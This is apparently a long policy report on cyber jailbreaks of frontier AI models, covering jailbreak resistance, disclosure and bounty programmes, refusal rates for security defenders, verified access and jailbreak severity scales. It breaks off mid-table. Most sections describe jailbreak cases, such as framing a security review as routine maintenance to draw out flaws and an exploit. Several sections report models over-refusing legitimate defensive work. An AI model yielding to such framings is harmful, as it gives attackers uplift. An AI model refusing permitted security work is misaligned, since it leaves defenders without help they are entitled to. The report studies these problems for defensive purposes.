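Anthropic went through a faster version of the cycle after the Amazon report. Within 18 days of the shutdown, it had trained a classifier to target the reported behaviour. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

That figure covers only one technique, so a classifier could score 99% and still miss a new technique every time. Anthropic's post gives no rate for other techniques, or for reworded versions of Amazon's. FAR.AI's tests are better evidence of wider resistance, because they took place about two weeks after Fable 5 returned and found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 prompts. But FAR.AI hadn't tested Fable 5 with the old classifier, so nobody can tell how much of that resistance came from the retraining.

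When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, so the 99% is also not the share of users who leave without an answer. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding, so some blocked users may get much the same help from the weaker model. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding only what Fable alone can do, but it makes the repair less of an obstacle than the percentage suggests. Anthropic has not said how many more legitimate coding requests the new classifier blocks.

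FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, thinks that defenders who keep repeating this cycle can win, after doubting it for a decade. He told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders now seem to have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed, extended help with harmful requests. An attacker has to make the request clear enough to get useful answers, then keep getting them over a long exchange without triggering any monitor. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards.

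This is probably too optimistic for hacking requests. AISI's testers took only hours to find some of their cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and Gleave is more pessimistic about dual-use work. He points out that writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, is not very different from writing part of an operating system. A developer can't make its safety margin very wide for such requests without blocking programmers who pay for the service.

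### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. It deals with biology, but the same gap exists in cybersecurity.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is an attempt to set a baseline. It starts from a defined set of common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. To meet it, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found combination from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

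A failed test is more informative than a passed one. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on prompts that two competitors' systems withstood, which is good evidence that better engineering would have helped. A model that passes has withstood a sample of fixed attacks, but it may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

The standard also sets no limit on false refusals, so a developer could meet its cybersecurity part by blocking nearly all security work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A government using the standard to buy a model for a security team would need to add a test of whether the model answers legitimate requests, or it might buy one the team can't use.

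A public standard can also lose value if developers train their models on the listed techniques, because passing would then be weaker evidence of how the models handle other attacks. FAR.AI has kept some attacks out of the test and plans to revise the standard as methods change, which should slow this loss.

### The argument over publication

Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica. Open results let outsiders check the developers' claims and compare companies. Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes his company's public tracker will start a "race to the top". Small developers can also use open tools to repair their own models. Liu and colleagues released their training method, data and evaluation software for this kind of reuse.

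The same material saves attackers work. FAR.AI's figure of $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and publishing the software would put everyone in that position.

Supporters of openness often appeal to software security. Anthropic notes that the security community has long considered it a net benefit to find flaws and disclose them responsibly, because a report is more useful to the people who can repair the flaw than to those who would exploit it. The analogy holds only in part, because thousands of organisations may learn from a public notice that they need to install a software patch, whereas only the developer of a hosted model can install the repair. The developer's customers therefore gain little from reading a working prompt, though they do gain from knowing which model is weak.

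Suppose that, in the earlier example, a published tool triples the attacker's chance of finding each weakness, from 10% to 30%. If the developer still misses one weakness in ten and all its repairs work, the attacker's overall chance rises from 18% to 46%. If the tool also cuts the developer's misses to a third, the attacker's overall chance stays at 18%. Publication therefore helps the defender when it reduces the developer's misses by a larger factor than it raises the attacker's chance of finding each weakness. If a company ignores what testers publish, its misses stay the same while the attacker's chance rises.

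Publishing scores without the prompts avoids much of this danger and keeps most of the pressure on developers whose models score poorly. But outsiders then have to trust the tester for more of the result.

### Withheld attacks, private reports and bounties

Testers mostly choose something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. FAR.AI gave companies an unredacted report before publication and removed operational details from the public version. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full text. Liu and colleagues say they reviewed their red-team data for unsafe content before releasing it.

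Outsiders who find a jailbreak can sometimes report it for money. Anthropic runs a paid programme, open to accepted applicants, for jailbreaks of its classifiers. It sets each payment using an internal rubric that includes how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 does not pay, but anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic has also said it is setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock.

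Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper argue in AI Frontiers that the routes for reporting jailbreaks are still inadequate. Many companies have no official one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require indefinite confidentiality, even after the flaw is fixed, and it is unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Developers also grade the reports themselves, using unpublished rubrics. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer dismissed a serious universal jailbreak as "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as top priority.

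Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead of a disclosure programme. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried those tools and found that the feedback button sent no acknowledgement and left no room to describe a method. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if a lasting repair takes years, that is a poor reason to make reporting difficult, since Google's engineers need to know what to repair. SpaceXAI's bounty terms direct reports about model behaviour to the email address from which Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply.

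A jailbreak that leaks before the repair is ready could do real harm, so Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept a temporary embargo. They want it to end after a repair or a fixed period, and they want an independent clearing house to grade reports and pass them to every affected company. They would model the clearing house on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it works only if developers choose to respond. FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, so it might benefit from a larger role for outside testers, but anyone can easily check that the reporting routes are missing.

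Anthropic's cyber programme meets most of these demands for one model and one subject, but its weak point is the lack of payment. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### Whether attackers use published search tools

There is good evidence that attackers use jailbreaks. AI Frontiers mentions Russian cybercriminals who have used them and reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. It does not describe either group running a search program, published or unpublished. Anthropic's and Talos's records of misuse do not describe anyone running one either, though such a case could easily be missing from them.

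Attackers seem more likely to copy techniques than to search for them. FAR.AI collected many of its building blocks from forums, chat servers and code repositories, and says that a person could find some of them in about fifteen minutes. Someone who can copy a working prompt doesn't need software to find one. For now, publishing working prompts is probably more dangerous than publishing search tools. That could change if developers block the prompts already in circulation.

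Developers could settle much of this question from their own logs. A published tool tends to build its prompts in recognisable ways, so a developer could compare blocked requests from before and after the tool's release and count the accounts that sent requests matching its patterns. The count would miss skilled attackers, who would disguise their prompts or search on an open-weight model first, but it would include the less skilled attackers, who have the most to gain from a ready-made tool.

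## What defenders gain from capable models and lose to refusals

A developer that fixes a jailbreak by making its classifier stricter will usually block some people trying to protect software. Whether the fix is worth making depends on how much those people gain from a capable model and how often the safeguards block them. There is plenty of evidence on the gains, mostly from the companies that sell the models, but less on refusals.

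### Finding flaws

The best-documented programme is Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations searched their software with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

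These are all Anthropic's or its partners' own figures. Mozilla's comparison is also uncontrolled, since the two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

OpenAI makes similar claims for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model for vetted users. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company says the model found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges, as well as two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Outsiders can partly check the Chrome claim because Google issued a fix with a public identifier, but they can't yet check the operating system claim because OpenAI hasn't named the system.

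Microsoft's release figures suggest that the increase is real. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the company shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, and attributes the volume to bug hunting with language models.

It is less clear how much of the gain depends on having the best model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If that is right, defenders would lose little when its developer withholds it.

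### Getting the flaws fixed

Anthropic also scans open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for this work gives the following totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms have reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
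| Reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step in getting reports out, and some maintainers have asked it to send them more slowly. In May the company said flaws of high or critical severity took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only the 75 out of 530 flaws that maintainers had fixed by then, so the typical flaw probably takes much longer.

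Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has checked Anthropic's figures against Anthropic's own ledger of findings. His count for November is lower still, at 217 fixed flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The magazine describes this as less than 0.5% of the 37,966 candidates, but it is nearly 0.6%. The comparison is also harsh, because most of the candidates have not been reviewed yet. The 217 fixed flaws are about 4% of the 5,276 ledger entries that Garrity counts as valid and unique.

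The difference between 217 and 629 is harder to explain. The ledger may lag behind the fixes, since a flaw's details are added to it only after the disclosure window closes. But in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had already found a similar mismatch in September and suspected poor record-keeping.

Garrity also found that Claude exaggerates the severity of flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Glasswing's headline figure of ten thousand serious flaws is less impressive if partners relied on the model's own ratings.

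The high rate of confirmed flaws (94.2% of those reviewed) also needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and has analysed 34. Nineteen of those weren't security flaws, and he confirmed six as low severity. His experience may not be typical, but a volunteer has to spend time on each report whether or not the flaw is real.

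Companies seem to fix their own code much faster than volunteers fix open-source software. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, its code-scanning product. It attributes the speed to customers being able to change the code themselves instead of relying on an outside volunteer. If so, a model that is better at finding flaws will do little for open-source software until maintainers get more help with repairs.

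### Getting the fixes installed

A fix protects nobody until people install it, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure installation. For example, when details of Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, leaked in November 2026, Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon. But each organisation then had to replace the Java runtime everywhere it used it, including inside every container image (a packaged copy of an application and the software it needs). Hackaday notes that tools that check an application's libraries for known flaws won't find this one.

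Administrators have good reasons not to install every update immediately. In April 2026, a Microsoft update could send some Windows servers into a restart loop (Help Net Security, *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*, 2026), and Microsoft had to issue an emergency fix. When a vendor releases over a thousand fixes in a month, careful testing takes longer, which gives attackers more time to use the flaws. Canonical now lets paying users of its Ubuntu operating system install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them, which saves time but leaves the testing to the customer.

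Administrators can at least choose what to patch first. Of roughly 95,000 flaws that received public identifiers in 2026, only about 200 had entered the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to Hackaday. But the agency adds a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack, so the first victims get no warning from the list.

### Four categories and a safety margin

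Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 sort cyber requests into four categories, by how much they offer attackers compared with defenders:

| Category | General example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sabotaging a water or power system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services an organisation exposes to the internet | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
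| Benign | Analysing logs after a break-in | Allow |

The boundaries between categories are matters of judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading detection software, and says it may move items between categories.

The safety margin blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It also protects against jailbreaks, since a prompt that gets only slightly past the boundary will unlock something harmless. Anthropic says all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

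The margin can change as classifiers improve. Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 but reports that the model makes fewer false refusals than Fable 5 did at launch, though more than Claude Opus 5 does. Anthropic also later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks far fewer harmless requests. It is unclear from either announcement how many security professionals the cyber margin still affects.

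### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a service receives 10,000 cyber requests, 10 of them malicious, and the developer can choose between two classifier settings. The numbers are invented.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked, of 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Legitimate requests blocked, of 9,990 | 100 (1%) | 999 (10%) |
| Share of all blocks that stop a malicious request | 6.5% | 0.9% |

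Even with the narrow margin, about 14 in 15 blocked requests come from legitimate users, because they far outnumber malicious ones. The wide margin blocks two more malicious requests and 899 more legitimate ones, or about 450 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one.

If each wrongful block costs a user $20 in lost time, the 899 wrongful blocks cost about $18,000. The wide margin is worthwhile if each of the two malicious requests would have caused more than about $9,000 of harm. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, which might reduce the cost of a wrongful block to, say, $5. The break-even point would then be about $2,250 of harm per malicious request.

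Only the harm that the model adds counts here. That harm may be close to zero for a flaw that every model can find, and a wide margin then does more harm than good. If only the newest model can find the flaw, the added harm could run to millions, which would justify annoying 450 programmers. Anthropic's rule of blocking only "high-uplift" searches for flaws follows this logic.

The averages also don't show which defenders wrongful blocks harm most. An engineer who gets one a month will hardly mind, but a responder in the middle of a break-in may lose an hour that matters a great deal.

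### How often models refuse authorised defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of what defenders lose to refusals. It analysed 2,390 single-message exchanges from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

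The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. The rate was 30.5% for prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% for other prompts. By task, it was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software, and zero for analysing logs.

These rates are probably too high. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases. One of them was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. If the program overcounted by the same proportion throughout, the true overall rate would be between 8% and 9%. The overcount is also likely to be larger for malware analysis than for other tasks, which makes the ranking of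 tasks less reliable.

Students' prompts that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorisation may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or may resemble the false claims that people use in jailbreaks.

Resending the refused prompts without the claims lowered the group's refusal rate to 13.7%, which is some evidence that the claims themselves contributed to the refusals. But some of those prompts would have succeeded on a second try anyway, so a fairer test would also have resent them unchanged.

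The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation. Judging from the published percentages, this rate seems to be based on only ten prompts, five of which the models refused, so it is weak evidence.

A model cannot check a claim that a user types, so it would be unwise to let the claim unlock anything. Treating the claim as a reason for suspicion is harder to justify, unless attackers make such claims much more often than defenders do. Developers could find out whether they do from their own records of confirmed misuse.

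### What practitioners report about current models

No developer or outside tester appears to have published a false refusal rate for authorised defensive work on the models now on sale. People usually quote Anthropic's statement in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* instead, that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK read this as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but the figure covers all sessions in which the safeguards trigger. The Hacker News (2026) points out that it includes correct blocks, so the rate of wrongful blocks across all sessions must be lower. The rate of wrongful blocks could be far higher for security professionals. If 3% of all sessions were security work, the safeguards could trigger in every one of them and the overall average could still be under 5%.

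The same practitioner's team found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards well over 5% of the time. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that in his first tests the service moved routine incident-response and forensic tasks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as benign. Both reports date from soon after the launch, and neither includes a count.

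Models sometimes refuse defenders' requests in the middle of an attack. Attackers broke into the open-source coding platform OpenCode in 2026, stole its keys to AI services and kept up the attack for two days. Leading models helped the defenders at first, but blocked their requests once the defenders tried to upload code that might be malicious. The team had to get special access from OpenAI to continue, according to an Axios report relayed by 72news.ru in *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026). Bianco (2026) calls this handicap during live incidents "the safety penalty" in an article of the same name for Cisco's Talos.

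Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, which means building a controlled attack. InternetUA's *ШІ все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) also reports that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even for users whom the developer has vetted. Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat, thinks this pushes law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models.

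Secrecy is another reason for that move, besides refusals. The security firm Crowdfense runs its flaw-finding on local models partly to keep valuable, unpublished flaws off other companies' computers. Some researchers hardly notice the limits. Blasting News' *IA e cybersecurity* (2026) mentions Giuseppe Cali, who uses AI only for the first stage of working out what a program does.

OpenAI expects some of the same trouble with Astra. Logan Kelly of the software vendor Waxell quotes OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate activity, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

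### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI both propose to solve the problem by relaxing safeguards for vetted users. Glasswing does this for selected organisations. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which had begun by May 2026, lifts certain safeguards for individual professionals.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outer filters, for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds the specialist cyber models, for authorised users who need to write exploits or test live systems. OpenAI measured how often each combination completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login check:

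| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

This is OpenAI's own test, and it measures whether the model responds, not whether the answer works. Removing the outer filters raised the response rate by only half a percentage point, because the model's refusal training blocked nearly everything the filters would have blocked. Vetting users therefore does little to get these requests answered unless the developer also trains a more willing model. OpenAI gives no comparable figures for the milder work that Blue is meant for.

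In the earlier example, suppose vetted professionals send 600 of the 999 legitimate requests that the wide margin blocks. Exempting them cuts the wrongful blocks to 399, and the classifier still stops 9 of the 10 malicious requests. If one of those ten comes from a stolen professional account, the classifier stops about 8 on average. The request from the stolen account also reaches a model with fewer safeguards, so it may do more damage than the others would have.

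The objections mostly concern who gets in:

- Small firms and independent researchers may not qualify. OpenAI considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which sounds easier for a large company to demonstrate than for someone working alone. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber initially went only to people defending critical infrastructure.
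- An attacker can steal an approved account.
- An approved employee can misuse one.

On the first objection, OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic's OSS Scanner lets open-source maintainers request a scan and receive the findings without needing access to the model. This helps maintainers find problems in their own code, though they have to sort the findings themselves. The scanner doesn't help independent researchers who study other people's software, and for them the objection still stands.

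To prevent account theft, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to sign in with a hardware security key, a physical device, since September 2026. SecurityBrief UK reports that organisations using the most permissive models could instead attest that their sign-in systems resist phishing. These measures should stop most password theft. But the OpenCode attackers stole API keys, which programs use to call AI services and which generally work without anyone signing in. Developers therefore also need to limit what each API key can do and watch for unusual use.

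Insiders are the hardest to guard against because they pass every identity check. OpenAI relies on monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and signed legal undertakings. These make misuse easier to trace and punish, which should deter an employee with a career to lose, but they may not stop the first attack. A developer can reduce the damage by giving each user only the access their job requires.

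Verified access is probably still better for high-risk work than blocking everyone, which leaves defenders with open-weight models, or trusting everyone's word, which would give attackers the same help as defenders. The programmes will be easier to judge when developers publish how many applicants they reject, how long approval takes and how often approved accounts turn out to be malicious.

### Equal access and the speed of patching

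Suppose attackers and defenders had exactly the same model, with no refusals for either. Once a vendor releases a fix, attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was, while defenders install it. If attackers need *E* days to build a working attack, and half of the remaining unpatched systems install the fix every *h* days, then

share of systems still exposed when attacks begin = 0.5^(*E*/*h*)

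With invented figures, this gives:

| Situation | *E* | *h* | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before capable models | 20 days | 10 days | 25% |
| Only the attackers speed up | 1 day | 10 days | 93% |
| Defenders patch ten times faster | 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| Both sides are twenty times faster | 1 day | 12 hours | 25% |

The share depends only on the ratio of the two speeds. But defenders still gain when both sides speed up equally, because the remaining systems also get their fixes twenty times sooner, which gives attackers less time to reach them.

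At present, attackers seem to be speeding up more than defenders. Google's threat researchers found at least one operation that no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Defenders still depend on people to test and install most fixes. In November, US federal agencies had three days to patch a flaw in OpenSSH, a remote-login program, and few private organisations work to such a deadline.

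Attackers can also find a flaw before any fix exists. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited one in VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual servers, for more than two months before the vendor released a patch. The OpenSSH developers say they have seen several cases of a second researcher independently finding a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Attackers with similar tools will presumably find some of the same flaws, so the thousands of reports on Anthropic's dashboard that still lack a fix are a danger. Closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months, which helps only defenders who can get their fixes out in that time.

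Which side gains more therefore depends on the software. Mozilla searched Firefox for flaws before releasing it, and browsers can update themselves, so equal access probably favours the defender there. It probably favours the attacker where thousands of organisations must update software by hand, or where old equipment no longer gets updates. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit in the long run, as developers catch more flaws before release, but warns of a risky period first. The small number of flaws known to be under attack is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that exploitation has not yet grown nearly as fast as discovery.

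Refusing exploit requests may slow attackers. But a model that also refuses to analyze logs or test patches slows defenders at the stage where they are already behind. Attackers have much less use for help with those tasks, so a developer that wants to narrow its safety margin could sensibly start by allowing them.

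## How the severity of a cyber jailbreak is graded

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer has to decide how quickly to fix it, how many legitimate requests it is willing to block in the process, and whether to keep selling the model in the meantime. The jailbreak's success rate is a poor guide to these decisions. Suppose one prompt gets a model to list a company's public servers 95 times out of 100, which a free scanner can also do. Another prompt works only twice in 100 tries, but it produces a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular browser. The developer should treat the second jailbreak as the emergency.

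As Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out, testing whether a model can complete a hacking task identifies a hazard and partly shows how often it might occur, but assessing the consequences takes separate work.

Governments also have to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and the stakes are higher for them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, lists possible responses, from patching one jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. In June 2026, US officials went straight to an order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market, while they and Anthropic still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed a severity scale soon afterwards, and the Frontier Model Forum published a similar one in November.

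### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic calls its scale, released in July 2026, an early draft. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 means that the answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
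- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

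The success rate still affects the level. Capability gain is lower if only some answers work and it takes an expert to tell which. Ease of weaponization also depends on reliability. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces Anthropic's shorter description of that axis, in which a jailbreak scores low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try.

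Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model's answers supply, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the user must know about handling language models. A jailbreak could therefore give even a professional hacker new capabilities but be so awkward to use that few hackers could make it work.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. But if capability gain is zero, the grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples of the highest and lowest levels. A public prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is CJS-0.

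Adding points roughly matches the uplift formula, whose factors multiply, because Anthropic describes the levels as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each is several times as serious as the one below. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. For example, if every point stood for a tenfold increase, 2 points for gain and 1 for breadth would mean 100 × 10 = 1,000, which is 3 points. The stop at zero has the same effect as multiplying by zero. The match is only approximate because Anthropic claims this spacing for the levels, not for the points on each axis.

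Adding the four scores also means that an easy jailbreak with a small gain can get the same total as a harder one with a larger gain. For example, a jailbreak with 1 point for gain and 5 across the other axes ties with one that has 4 for gain and 2 across the others. Giving them the same total is defensible if the easier jailbreak reaches many more attackers, but the two call for different responses, so a developer should publish the four scores along with the level.

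The level from the total is a minimum. A grader may raise it but not lower it, and Anthropic gives three possible reasons:

- a single answer is dangerous enough to need a response by itself;
- the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness;
- the jailbreak can be combined with other unfixed ones to do more harm.

The rule prevents a developer from lowering a high score after the calculation, but not from scoring capability gain too low in the first place. It is also unclear whether a grader may raise the score of a jailbreak that stopped at zero, and Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether to raise a score.

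### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic grades its imagined Log4Shell jailbreak at two dates, December 2021 and today, to illustrate how the same behaviour can get different levels.

If we assume that no other tool could find the flaw in 2021, the jailbreak scores well above zero for capability gain and receives a level higher than CJS-0. Today the model does the same thing, but the attacker has better alternatives, so the capability gain is zero, grading stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

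The 2021 case also shows why Anthropic lets graders raise a level. If the technique had found only Log4Shell, it would have scored 0 for breadth. It might also have scored poorly on the last two axes if it was hard to use and few people knew of it. Yet Anthropic gives a hidden critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an answer that may justify a higher level, even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

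Today's CJS-0 rating measures the severity of the jailbreak, not of the Log4Shell flaw. An attacker can still exploit Log4Shell against a company that never installed the fix, but doesn't need the jailbreak to do it.

A level can therefore go out of date even if the model and the prompt stay the same. If a developer published "CJS-3" without a date or a list of the tools it compared, readers could not tell whether the level still applied.

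### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

The framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical.

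| Component | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
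| Ease of discovery | The search needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

Tom's Hardware describes capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. This presumably means that a jailbreak that adds little capability can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find and use, and that a very powerful one can't get the lowest rating just because it is narrow or difficult. If so, the Forum lets scores offset each other less than Anthropic does.

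At least in this account, the Forum's capability-gain component defines a score of 0 by comparison with other tools, but a score of 3 by comparison with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a weak model, one no better at hacking than free software, would fit both descriptions. The Forum's emphasis on gain over other tools suggests that the score should be 0, and the Forum could easily clarify this before the final version.

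| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | Jailbreak Rating Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Anthropic, with partners | Frontier Model Forum |
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain (0 to 4) and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope (0 to 3 each) |
| How easily he gets and uses it | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery (0 to 3 each) |
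| Role of capability gain | Grading stops at zero | Floor and ceiling for the rating |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Status | Early draft | Version 1.0, open for comment |

Both resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns against copying its weaknesses. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. Anthropic's scale likewise leaves out what the model can reach. The same jailbreak is a bigger problem for a company whose agent controls its production systems than for one with a customer-service chatbot, so each company would have to adjust the severity level for itself. Resilient Cyber expects most won't bother, because most didn't adjust their CVSS scores.

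Evidence that attackers are using a jailbreak would be easier to add, because the developer of a hosted model can search its own logs for accounts using a reported technique. A jailbreak that attackers already use deserves a faster response than an otherwise identical one that they don't use.

### Grading the Amazon finding

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find several flaws in code by presenting a security review as ordinary maintenance. In one case the model also wrote a demonstration exploit. Anthropic reports that weaker models on the market could do the same.

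If Anthropic is right, the capability gain is zero, and grading on its own scale stops at CJS-0. The Forum would also score the capability gain as zero, which means the developer should handle the jailbreak through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings, though the jailbreak could still be harmful. Neither result would support an emergency shutdown.

Suppose that Anthropic is wrong, and the technique also lets Fable find and exploit flaws that only a Mythos-class model can handle. The table applies the Forum's components to both cases, with illustrative scores.

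| Component | Evidence | If Anthropic is right | If Anthropic is wrong |
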